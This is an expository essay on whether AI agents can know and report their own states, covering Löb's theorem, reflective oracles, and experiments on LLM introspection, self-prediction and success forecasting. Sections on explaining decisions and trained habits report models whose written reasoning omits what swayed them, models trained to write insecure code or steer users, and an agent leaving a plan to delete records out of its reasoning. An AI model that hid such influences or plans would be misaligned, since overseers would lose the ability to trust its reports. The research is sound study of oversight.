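Martin Löb published his theorem in 1955. It applies to formal systems of proof that can express ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

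□(□P → P) → □P

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians construct in much the same way as a quine. Let S be the sentence "If S is provable, then P." Assume the system has proved that if P is provable, then P is true. Now suppose S is provable. The system can verify the proof of S, so it can also prove that S is provable. Combining this with S gives a proof of P, so by the assumption P is true. The system has therefore proved that if S is provable, then P. This conclusion is S itself, so the system can also prove that S is provable, and P follows.

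Demski and Garrabrant use the term "spurious proof" for the agent's proof that the five is better. The agent takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten would get it nothing, and this is true only because it takes the five. Thinking longer doesn't help the agent, because the proof contains no mistake.

One of several proposed repairs is for the agent to search for proofs of what both bills pay, starting with the shortest, and take the bill that pays more according to the first proof it finds. In this simple world it would take the ten, because the proof that calculates the payments is very short. But if the world calculated the same payments in a more complicated way, that proof would get longer, while the spurious proof could skip the calculation and stay short.

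Adding some uncertainty doesn't reliably help either. An agent that always goes left might believe that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would then expect going right to be a disaster, because it imagines doing so with damaged circuits.

Another repair is to make the agent occasionally try each option. The agent mustn't be able to predict when this will happen, so Demski and Garrabrant suggest that it should take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. It will eventually learn that taking the ten pays ten, but some acts have different consequences when they are predictable. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A rare, random theft might go unpredicted or unpunished, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent with a policy of stealing.

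The robot planners described earlier avoid the problem because they work out what would follow from each command without predicting which one the robot will issue. The billing agent could decide most questions this way, but somebody would first have to separate the agent from the rest of its world, which Demski and Garrabrant consider most of the work. How to separate them is less clear when the world contains copies or good predictors of the agent, because it may be impossible for the agent's action to change while theirs stay the same. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show that it is unclear how an agent inside the world should work out what would happen if it acted differently, not to warn that future machines will pick up the wrong bill.

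### Trusting one's own proofs

Löb's theorem also limits how far an agent can trust its own reasoning. If a system can prove "if I can prove S, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. A consistent system can't prove that 0 = 1, so it can't prove "if I can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". It therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

This is a problem for an agent that acts only on what it can prove. Suppose the billing agent plans to leave half the job to an upgraded version of itself, and first tries to prove that any step its successor proves safe really is safe. If the successor uses the same rules of proof or stronger ones, the agent can't prove this in general. It could check every step itself, but then handing over the work would achieve little. It might be able to prove that a successor with weaker rules is reliable, but that successor could trust only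 a still weaker one.

An agent that keeps learning has the same difficulty with its own future reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a driver plans a route through an unfamiliar city without planning every step, trusting that they can work out the details later. If an agent justifies this trust by assuming that whatever it proves is true, its reasoning is inconsistent. If it trusts its future self without any reason, it may put off a task forever, because it is always confident that it will do it later. The known solutions cover only limited cases, such as agents that aim for a good enough result instead of the best one.

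This matters less for an agent that can act on evidence short of proof. The billing agent could test its successor on old jobs and trust it if it did well. The firm might decide whether to trust the billing agent in the same way. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out such evidence, but a good record on old jobs can't guarantee success on new ones.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues use the game of matching pennies to examine what happens when agents try to predict one another. Two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly. Whatever they choose, one player loses and should have chosen differently, which is the same contradiction as the contrary agent's, but spread across two programs.

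Their solution uses a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that computer scientists use to study questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult it. With ordinary oracles, such questions require a stronger oracle, and questions about programs that consult the stronger one require a still stronger one, without end. The questions put to a reflective oracle take the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M is sure to finish and output 0 or 1. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

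A contrary program asks an oracle whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q is more than one half, the oracle must always answer yes, so q is 1 and the program never outputs 1. If 1 − q is less than one half, the oracle must always answer no, so q is 0 and the program always outputs 1. Both cases are contradictory. The only consistent value is q = 1/2, where the program outputs 1 half the time and the oracle may answer at random because the probability is exactly at the threshold.

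Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets these conditions for all such programs at once. The oracle makes a correct forecast possible, but only as a probability, so nobody can predict from it what the contrary program will do on a particular occasion.

An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions. It first puts their payoffs, u₀ and u₁, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

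(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

This probability is greater than one half exactly when action 1 is better. For example, if action 1 is taking the ten, worth 1, and the alternative is taking the five, worth 0.5, the probability is 0.75. The oracle therefore answers yes, and the agent takes the ten. But the method already assumes a model in which the action is an input, so the oracle hasn't solved the five-and-ten problem.

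When several of these agents play a game, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, for example, each plays heads half the time. For every equilibrium, there is also a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it. Each agent can treat the others as ordinary parts of the world, whereas game theorists usually treat players as a special part of their models.

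No algorithm can implement a reflective oracle, even with access to random numbers. Suppose an ordinary program could. Another program could then read its code and estimate, as closely as needed, the probability that it would answer yes to any question. A new contrary agent could estimate this probability for the question about itself, then output 0 if the estimate was above one half and 1 otherwise, using no randomness of its own. If the agent outputs 0, the supposed oracle should never answer yes, but the estimate was above one half. If it outputs 1, the supposed oracle should always answer yes, but the estimate was one half or less.

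More limited versions are possible. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to construct a game whose equilibrium gives the answers to a finite set of questions, and algorithms exist for finding such equilibria. The programs must ask the oracle only questions from that set, and only a limited number of times. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that some full reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its guesses until they settle on the oracle's behaviour. The program has no general way to tell when they have settled, so this method is of little use to an agent with a deadline.

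The same work doubts that anyone can justify assuming that all the players share one oracle. Sharing an oracle matters when a game has more than one equilibrium. Suppose two agents would each profit from being the only bidder for a job, but would both lose money if they both bid. In one equilibrium only the first agent bids, and in another only the second does. If the agents consulted different oracles, each might bid because it expected the other not to.

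## What language models can report about themselves

A language model can answer in plain English when asked what it is doing, but it is hard to tell what the answer depends on. It is a neural network trained to continue text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its training text includes many people's descriptions of their own thoughts, so it can produce a fluent self-description by writing what a person would write, whether or not the description matches anything inside the network.

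In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, including brainstorming, picturing the animals on the savanna, and reading the poem aloud several times while adjusting the rhythm. It couldn't read aloud, and this version didn't write drafts before answering. On a generous reading, other steps match real events in the network, since the rhymes in the first lines did influence the later ones. But Comșa and Shanahan think the model was most probably imitating how writers talk about their work.

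A language model's description of itself can be accurate without depending on its internal state. For example, a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, only because its developers trained it to say so. To show that a report depends on an internal state, an experimenter has to change the state and see whether the report changes, or find that the model accurately reports something about itself that it couldn't have learned elsewhere.

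### Introspection and privileged access

Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Their positive example is a model's report of its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. Users choose the temperature when they run the model, so the model can't have learned the current value in training. It also can't copy the answer from human self-descriptions, because people have no such setting. At a low temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro's reply described the setting as "relatively low" and gave its consistent, focused answers as the reason. At a high temperature, its reply rambled and stated that it had no such setting. Comșa and Shanahan accept the correct answer as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature shaped the text and the text led to the answer.

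Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this standard for introspection is too generous. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. She correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but anyone in the room could have learned it the same way. They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less. This requires privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that an outside observer lacks.

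They then repeated the temperature test with four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families. They asked for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, regardless of the real setting. They also showed each sentence and its prompt to the other models. The model that wrote the sentence judged its temperature no more accurately than the others did, and none did better than guessing.

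Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), three of the same researchers, had already found something similar for grammar in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked 21 open models for judgements such as whether a sentence was grammatical. They then compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to sentences, which researchers can read directly when a model is open. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

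It seems clearest to use "introspection" for the causal connection between an agent's state and its report of that state, and "privileged access" for the agent's advantage over observers, because the two matter for different reasons. The firm has no reason to believe the billing agent's report about itself if the report has no causal connection to the state it describes. If there is a connection but the agent worked out the report by rereading its own output, the report may be true and useful, but the firm could have got the same information from an independent program with no stake in the answer.

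### Predicting one's own answers

The most direct test of privileged access gives two models the same evidence about one of them and compares their predictions. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, among others. The comparison in which both predict Llama went as follows:

1. The team recorded Llama's answers to many prompts, such as the start of a sentence to complete or a list of animals to continue.
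2. It fine-tuned Llama, meaning that it trained the model further on a specialised set of examples, to answer questions about those answers. For instance, what would the second character of its output be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount"?
3. It fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same kind and number of examples, all of them about the fine-tuned Llama.
4. It tested both on kinds of prompt that had not appeared in their training. Neither model could write out any reasoning first.

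Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time, although GPT-4o was the stronger model in general. GPT-4o also predicted its own behavior better than Llama did, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

Before the special training, these models showed little self-knowledge. GPT-4o scored 32.6%, and the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Even after training, the older GPT-3.5 gained an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

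Two further results make it harder to explain the advantage as better memory for the training examples. First, training Llama on itself improved its calibration on one task, although the training examples contained only its most likely answer, never the frequencies. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a calibrated prediction gives the letter "a" a 70% chance of coming second. The average gap between Llama's predictions and its real frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after it was trained on itself, but only to 21.3 with cross-prediction training. Second, the team changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

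Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, with earlier layers of the network computing that the sentence would continue with "Fuji" and later layers picking out the "u". This doesn't conflict with the proof that an agent can't finish an exact simulation of its own decision in time to use it, because the model is simulating its answer to a different and shorter question. The time limit still matters for longer answers, because a network can't work through a whole story internally before it produces its first token. When asked for the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of their response, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

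Self-prediction fails the standard set by Song and colleagues if that standard is taken literally. An outsider who can run Llama could give it the original prompt and read the second character of its output, which takes no more computation than asking for a prediction and is much more reliable. Binder and colleagues concede that their tasks therefore have no practical use. Song and colleagues still cite the experiment as evidence of privileged access, which seems right if the outsider has only a record of past behaviour. A client deciding whether to hire the billing agent is in roughly that position, since the client can't run next month's job in advance.

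Newer models may need less training to do this. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four tasks without fine-tuning them. The tasks included predicting one of the first ten words of their answer and working out which of several paraphrased questions had produced their answer. On average, a model predicted its own behavior better than other models did (p = 0.021). The size of this advantage is hard to judge, because the paper describes the comparison group as all the other models in one place and as the best-scoring ones in another. A model that did well on one task often did poorly on another.

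In the task closest to a real decision, the models had to predict, without reasoning first, how they would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. The predictions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were much closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this as definitive evidence that the model has access to its longer-term behaviour. However, they also found that asking another model for a prediction spread its attention over more of the dilemma. The request may therefore have made GPT-5.2 consider the dilemma more carefully, rather than access what it would later decide.

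### Planting a concept in the network

In self-prediction experiments, researchers infer that a model has access to an internal state from its success at a task. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed the state directly. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded the activations of several Claude models in response to "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for other words, and treated the difference as the model's representation of bread. He then added this difference to the model's activations while it was doing something else. Beforehand, he told the model that he might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

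Lindsey looked for four things in the model's answer. It has to be accurate, and it has to depend causally on the injected state. That influence must also stay inside the network, so the answer doesn't count if the model infers the thought from its own repeated writing about bread. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it has the thought, and not merely be more likely to write the word. Lindsey had no direct test for this last condition, so he asked a yes-or-no question, since being more likely to write "bread" doesn't by itself produce a "yes".

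When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed it before writing the word and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. With nothing injected, none of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it more agreeable. To test whether it was claiming detections as a pretext for mentioning the word, Lindsey invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded 18% of the time.

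Four out of five attempts therefore failed. In one, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections produced garbled text or made the model seem absorbed in the concept. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept. The successful reports also included details that nobody could check, such as the claim that a thought felt overly intense. Lindsey warns that the model may have made these up, so a correct report could still be mostly invented.

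### What produces the reports

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the experiment on open models, where researchers can examine the network. Most of its results come from tests of 500 concepts on Google's Gemma 3 27B. It separates detecting an injection from naming the concept, because naming is easier to explain. Adding "bread" to a late layer, for example, unsurprisingly makes the model write "bread". Detecting the injection requires a mechanism that responds to it being out of place.

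The study traces detection to two groups of features, which are patterns of activity in the network. By default, features in later layers push the model to answer "no". Features just after the injection point respond to the disturbance and suppress those later features. Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on the same later ones. Naming the concept depends on largely separate processes in later layers.

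The study also tested whether the model detected concepts only because they happened to lie along a direction in the network that favours "yes". If so, injecting the difference between two concepts and injecting its opposite shouldn't both trigger detection. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both injections triggered detection in 23.3% of cases. A single direction accounted for a good part of the results, but not all of them.

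The ability to detect injected thoughts seems to come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Researchers also tested copies of OLMo, another open model, saved at different stages of training. Training on examples of good answers didn't help OLMo distinguish trials with an injected thought from trials without one. It learned to do this only from training that contrasted a preferred answer with a rejected one. Such pairs from any single subject had some effect, so the ability doesn't seem to depend on examples about introspection.

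The same training also hides some of the ability, so a model's denial is weak evidence that it has nothing to detect. Models learn to refuse certain requests, and perhaps to deny having thoughts or internal states. When the researchers removed the activity associated with refusal from Gemma, detection at a moderate strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The share of trials in which the model both detected and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. A small learned adjustment to the network raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts it hadn't been trained on, without adding false alarms.

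A model's report about itself also depends on its persona, the character it presents. Gemma did best when answering as its usual assistant. When the researchers put the same question inside a story about an AI, Gemma reported false detections. Asking a model to play a candid version of itself to get a more honest report would be a mistake.

These experiments are good evidence for introspection in the causal sense. They also support the claim that a model has privileged access compared with an observer who sees only its input and output, since nothing in the text reveals an injection before the model mentions it. An observer who can read the activations might detect the injection at least as well as the model does. The injected states are artificial, and Lindsey is unsure how the results carry over to states that arise during ordinary work. The billing agent's client wants to know about one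 of these ordinary states, namely whether the agent guessed a figure.

### Controlling an internal state

Access to its internal states would also be useful to an agent that could change them on purpose. Lindsey asked models to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how strongly the word showed up in their activations. In all the models he tested, it showed up more strongly when he told them to think about it than when he told them not to, but in both cases it was above its usual level. However, the instruction contained the word, so a model could produce this result without knowing anything about its activations.

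*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) removed this clue. It adapted a method from neuroscience in which people learn to enlarge a circle on a screen without being told that its size reflects a pattern in their brain activity. In the adapted version, a model repeats one fixed sentence for 50 turns and gets a score after each turn. The score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to estimate, for example, how positive the sentence is. The model is told to raise the score but not what it measures. Because the sentence stays the same, someone reading the conversation can't work out what is being scored.

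In tests of sentiment in four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, activations drifted towards the positive whether the scores rewarded positive activations, rewarded negative ones or were random. If the models could control this state, the two reward schemes should have moved the activations in opposite directions. Across three sets of sentences, some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and were not consistent across models and topics.

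Aoki and colleagues conclude that an earlier study claiming such control could have measured something simpler, because its models saw examples with obvious themes and could succeed by writing another sentence on the same theme. The new test is also much harder. The model had to discover what was being scored as well as change it, and it had little to experiment with because its words were fixed and random sampling was turned off. The failure therefore doesn't rule out control of a state the model can already identify, but no experiment here has shown such control without a clue in the prompt.

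### Describing a trained habit

Developers may train habits into an agent without telling it about them. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, found that fine-tuned models can describe habits that their training examples showed but never mentioned. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated this in the same three settings, training one model to prefer gambles to smaller guaranteed rewards, another to write insecure code, and a third to get the other person in a conversation to say a secret word. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

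With a very small change to one layer of each network, all the answers about risk and 85% of those about code matched the trained habit. For the word game, 66% matched with one secret word and 56% with another. The game involves a more complicated habit, and its questions were harder, since some asked for a film title containing the secret word.

The team could reproduce these self-descriptions by adding a single fixed pattern to the activations instead of retraining the model. This suggests that some of the self-descriptions may just be further instances of the trained habit. A push towards risk would make a model choose gambles and also answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, without the model having found out anything about its choices. The pattern for risk barely affected answers about code, and vice versa, so the training doesn't seem to give a model a general ability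 to inspect its habits.

A report of this kind can still be a useful warning. Training a model on certain bad examples, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, can make it harmful in unrelated ways. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 this way and then retrained it to remove the harmful behavior. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and retrained versions rated themselves. A model that has become harmful might rate itself as harmful for the same reason that it gives other bad answers, but the rating would still be informative. It would be less informative if the model had something to gain from a good rating.

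Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, have stronger evidence that a report and a habit can share a cause. They trained models to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Each character had random preferences over five features, which set the value of a product x as

U(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the product's score on feature i, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the feature's lowest and highest possible scores, and pᵢ is the weight the character gives the feature. Gregor Samsa, choosing a washing machine, might care a lot about noise and very little about price. The team showed the models only pairs of products and the right choice, never the weights. They then estimated the weights from each model's choices and, in a separate conversation, asked the model to state them. Because the weights were random, the models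 couldn't guess them from common sense.

A 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 learned to choose well long before it could accurately report the preferences behind its choices, a skill it was never trained in. Early in training, the preference weights behind its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with those behind its choices. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but didn't learn to report their preferences accurately, and two of them tended to report the opposite of their actual preferences.

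The team proposes that for a model to report a preference accurately, the preference must be stored early enough in the network for the processes that produce words to use it. When the team removed the trained changes layer by layer, it found that the model that reported its preferences accurately stored them five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model forced the preferences into early layers and made the model's reports much more accurate.

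This also suggests a way to check reports without knowing the right answer. Atkinson and colleagues measured which parts of the trained network mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. On a scale where 1 means the two patterns are identical, the overlap averaged 0.34 in 32 networks that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. An auditor could in principle use such a measure on claims that are impractical to test directly, but so far it has worked only for simple preferences that researchers had instilled in the networks.

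None of these experiments establishes privileged access. Someone who read the training examples could see that the examples favoured risk, or estimate Gregor Samsa's weights from his choices. Binder and colleagues exclude such facts from their definition of introspection because the training data implies them. The important lesson for the billing agent is that an agent can do something well and still be unable to describe how.

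### Knowing whether an answer is right

A model's knowledge of its own errors matters more commercially than its knowledge of planted concepts, because an agent that bids for work benefits from knowing how often it succeeds. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's activations contain information about its correctness that another model's don't. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used that model's own activations on the question, and others used a different model's activations on the same question.

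On the full set of questions, a model's own activations were not consistently better than another model's for predicting whether its answers were right. But the three models tested, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so activations that predict whether Gemma will be right usually predict the same for Llama. The team therefore looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, a model's own activations did better by about 5% in all nine comparisons on factual questions, but had no advantage in mathematics.

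The difference between subjects makes sense because whether a model remembers a particular fact depends on accidents of its training that other models don't share, while a hard equation is probably hard for every model for similar reasons. The advantage on facts also grew in the deeper layers, which is consistent with looking something up in memory.

However, a probe extracted this information from the activations. The experiment doesn't show that the model can use it when someone asks whether it is sure. A firm that wants to know whether the billing agent will get its calculations right may do about as well by asking a second model that reads the same problems as by asking the agent.

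The evidence for privileged access therefore covers only a few narrow kinds of state, and it depends on what the observer can see. Fine-tuned models correctly predicted their own short answers about half the time. Opus 4.1 noticed and named about one in five planted concepts, though changes to an open model show that such figures can understate what a network can detect. A model's advantage over an outside observer in judging its own factual answers is small and doesn't yet amount to a report. There is no comparable evidence for temperature, grammatical knowledge or correctness in mathematics.

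### Explaining a decision

When the billing firm asks why certain records are missing, it wants to know what caused a particular decision. Identifying a cause is harder than reporting a state, because the agent has to work out which of the things present at the time made the difference. Models get this wrong even for simple tasks, and Lindsey notes that they can misdescribe how they do their own calculations.

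Another of his experiments shows that a model can have some real access to its earlier states and still be misled by it. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a model's previous answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally said the word was an accident. But if he also added the representation of bread to the activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. The model apparently judged whether it had meant the word from its earlier activations as well as the text. Its acceptance was still wrong, because he had inserted the word.

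Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is better evidence of how they reached the answer than an explanation given afterwards, because the reasoning can affect the answer. But it may leave out something else that affected the answer. Researchers test for this by adding a cue to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If adding the cue makes the model switch to A, a faithful account should mention the cue.

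Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In most cases, someone reading the reasoning would have found an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had led to it.

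A model's written reasoning can be useful to an overseer even when it is incomplete. The model may leave out a harmless hint but still write down a plan to delete records, which the overseer would care about much more. But it may also leave out the plan, with nothing in the text to show that something is missing.

Models also have no clear advantage over outside observers in predicting what sways them. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Its predictions were right 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing, but GPT-4o, which had a good record of Llama's past behaviour, predicted Llama's responses with 76.5% accuracy.

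Training a model to admit misconduct may make it mention such influences more often, but only if it can identify them. The billing firm has a better option when it can rerun the work. If it suspects that a misleading note in the client's files led the agent to drop the records, it can run the same job several times with and without the note and see whether the agent keeps the records.

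## What it is worth to an agent to know its own abilities

Self-knowledge helps an agent only if it changes what the agent does. The value of a piece of self-knowledge is how much it improves the result the agent can expect. If the billing agent would take every job no matter what it learned about its skills, learning about them has no value to it.

Suppose each job pays $100 if the agent succeeds and costs it $150 if it fails. If its chance of success is p, its expected profit from accepting is

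100p − 150(1 − p) = 250p − 150

so it should accept when p is above 60%. Half of the jobs on offer suit the agent, which completes 90% of them. The other half don't, and it completes only 30% of those. A suitable job is therefore worth $75 on average, and an unsuitable one loses $75.

| What the agent knows | What it does | Expected profit per job offered |
|---|---|---|
| Only its average success rate, 60% | Accepts everything | $0 |
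| The kind of job, from a self-test that is right 80% of the time | Accepts jobs that pass the test | $22.50 |
| The kind of job, for certain | Accepts suitable jobs | $37.50 |

The last agent makes $75 on half the jobs and nothing on the rest. The agent with the self-test accepts 80% of the suitable jobs and 20% of the unsuitable ones, so its expected profit per job is 0.5 × 0.8 × $75 − 0.5 × 0.2 × $75 = $22.50. A test that is right half the time is worth nothing, and each extra ten percentage points of accuracy adds $7.50.

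### Calibration and discrimination

The agent that knows only its average success rate is perfectly calibrated, because it predicts a 60% chance of success for every job and completes 60% of them. But its calibration doesn't help it here, because it lacks discrimination, the ability to tell the jobs it will complete from the ones it will fail.

An agent can also have good discrimination and gain nothing from it. Suppose it can always tell the two kinds of job apart, but thinks it will complete 95% of the suitable ones and 70% of the others. Both figures are above 60%, so it accepts every job and makes no profit. This agent is easier to fix than one that rates every job at 60%, because its record will soon show that it completes only 30% of the jobs it rates at 70%. The other agent can't learn from its success rate which jobs to avoid.

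The example uses the penalty at which self-knowledge is worth the most. If failure cost less than about $43, even the unsuitable jobs would be profitable, and the agent could accept every job. If it cost more than $900, no job would be worth taking. Knowing its average success rate can also save an agent money when that rate is far enough from the break-even point. An agent that completed half of its jobs but believed it completed 70% would accept them all and lose an average of $25 per job, a loss it would avoid if it learned the true rate.

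### Paying to find out

The billing agent could test itself by converting a few sample records before it bids, but this takes computing time and delays the bid. In the example, the 80% test is worth running if it costs less than $22.50 per job offered, and a perfect test is worth at most $15 more.

Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to an agent's own thinking. Their subject is called metareasoning, which is reasoning about how much to reason. The value of a computation is

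(expected value of the choice the agent will make after it) − (expected value of the choice it would make now) − (cost of the computation)

The agent should keep thinking or testing only while the expected improvement in its choice outweighs the time and resources used. A computation that can't change the choice is never worth running, however much the agent would learn from it.

It can be hard to tell which computations qualify. Suppose the billing agent has passed one 80% self-test and could run a second, equally accurate and independent of the first. If it passes again, it accepts the job, as it would have done anyway. If it fails, the two results cancel out and accepting is worth $0, the same as declining. The second test has no value on its own, so an agent that considers only the next test will stop. But an agent that plans to run a third test whenever the first two disagree expects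 $29.70 per job offered, before the cost of testing, compared with $22.50 if it stops after one. The plan takes 1.32 extra tests on average, so it is better than stopping if each test costs less than about $5.45. Real self-tests are less useful than this because they are rarely independent, and an agent that repeats a test may repeat the same mistake.

Deciding whether to run another test also takes computation, so it seems that the agent should first decide whether that decision is worth making, and so on without end. Practical systems stop this regress with a rule that takes almost no computation to apply. A designer can fix the number of tests, set a time limit, or work out from old jobs when further testing stopped helping. Alternatively, the agent can roughly estimate the gain from one more step and accept that it will sometimes stop too early. The rule doesn't have to be optimal, as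 long as its mistakes do less harm than further deliberation would.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report the cost of two kinds of check. They gave three models 100 difficult software tasks, then had a second agent built on the same model review each result and estimate the chance that it was correct. An ordinary review cost $0.23 per task, and one in which the reviewer had to look for bugs first cost $0.52.

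Whether the searching review is worth the extra 29 cents depends on the model. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence by 11 percentage points on successful work and 12 on failed work, so it did not help tell the two apart. Statistically correcting the cheaper estimates, using known outcomes, produced much better calibration. With Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell by 16 points on failed work and 8 on successful work, and the gap was wider still with Gemini 3 Pro. These differences would be useful if real, but neither was statistically significant.

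### Whether language models can predict their own success

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. In the $100 example, the 80% self-test would score 0.69. Even an agent that always knew whether a job was suitable would score only 0.81, because some suitable jobs fail and some unsuitable ones succeed.

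Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts before the work began, when the forecasting agent could read the code but not run or change it. The scores were 0.64 for Claude, 0.62 for GPT and 0.53 for Gemini, all below the level of the 80% self-test. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, though it completed 22% of the tasks. Nearly all its forecasts were at the top of the scale, so they could hardly be used to rank the tasks.

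Ordinary reviews of the finished work scored slightly lower than the advance forecasts for all three models, although the differences are within the range of chance. The reviewers were also far too optimistic. GPT's reviewer gave an average 73% chance of success, when the true rate was 35%. On one task involving a browser's dark mode, the advance forecast was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. The reviewer saw sensible-looking code and gave it an 82% chance, but it failed. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was.

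Claude also could not reliably tell from partial work whether it would complete a task. Its average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, but it fell about as much on tasks that Claude went on to complete. An agent that gave up when it lost confidence would have abandoned some tasks that it would otherwise have completed.

The network's activations may contain better information about whether an agent will succeed. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success from the activations of three fairly small models as they worked on command-line, database and Python tasks. These predictions consistently beat ones based on the models' output, and required no extra prompts or repeated runs. Whoever operates the model could therefore use them as a check with little extra computation,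 though the agent itself may not be able to.

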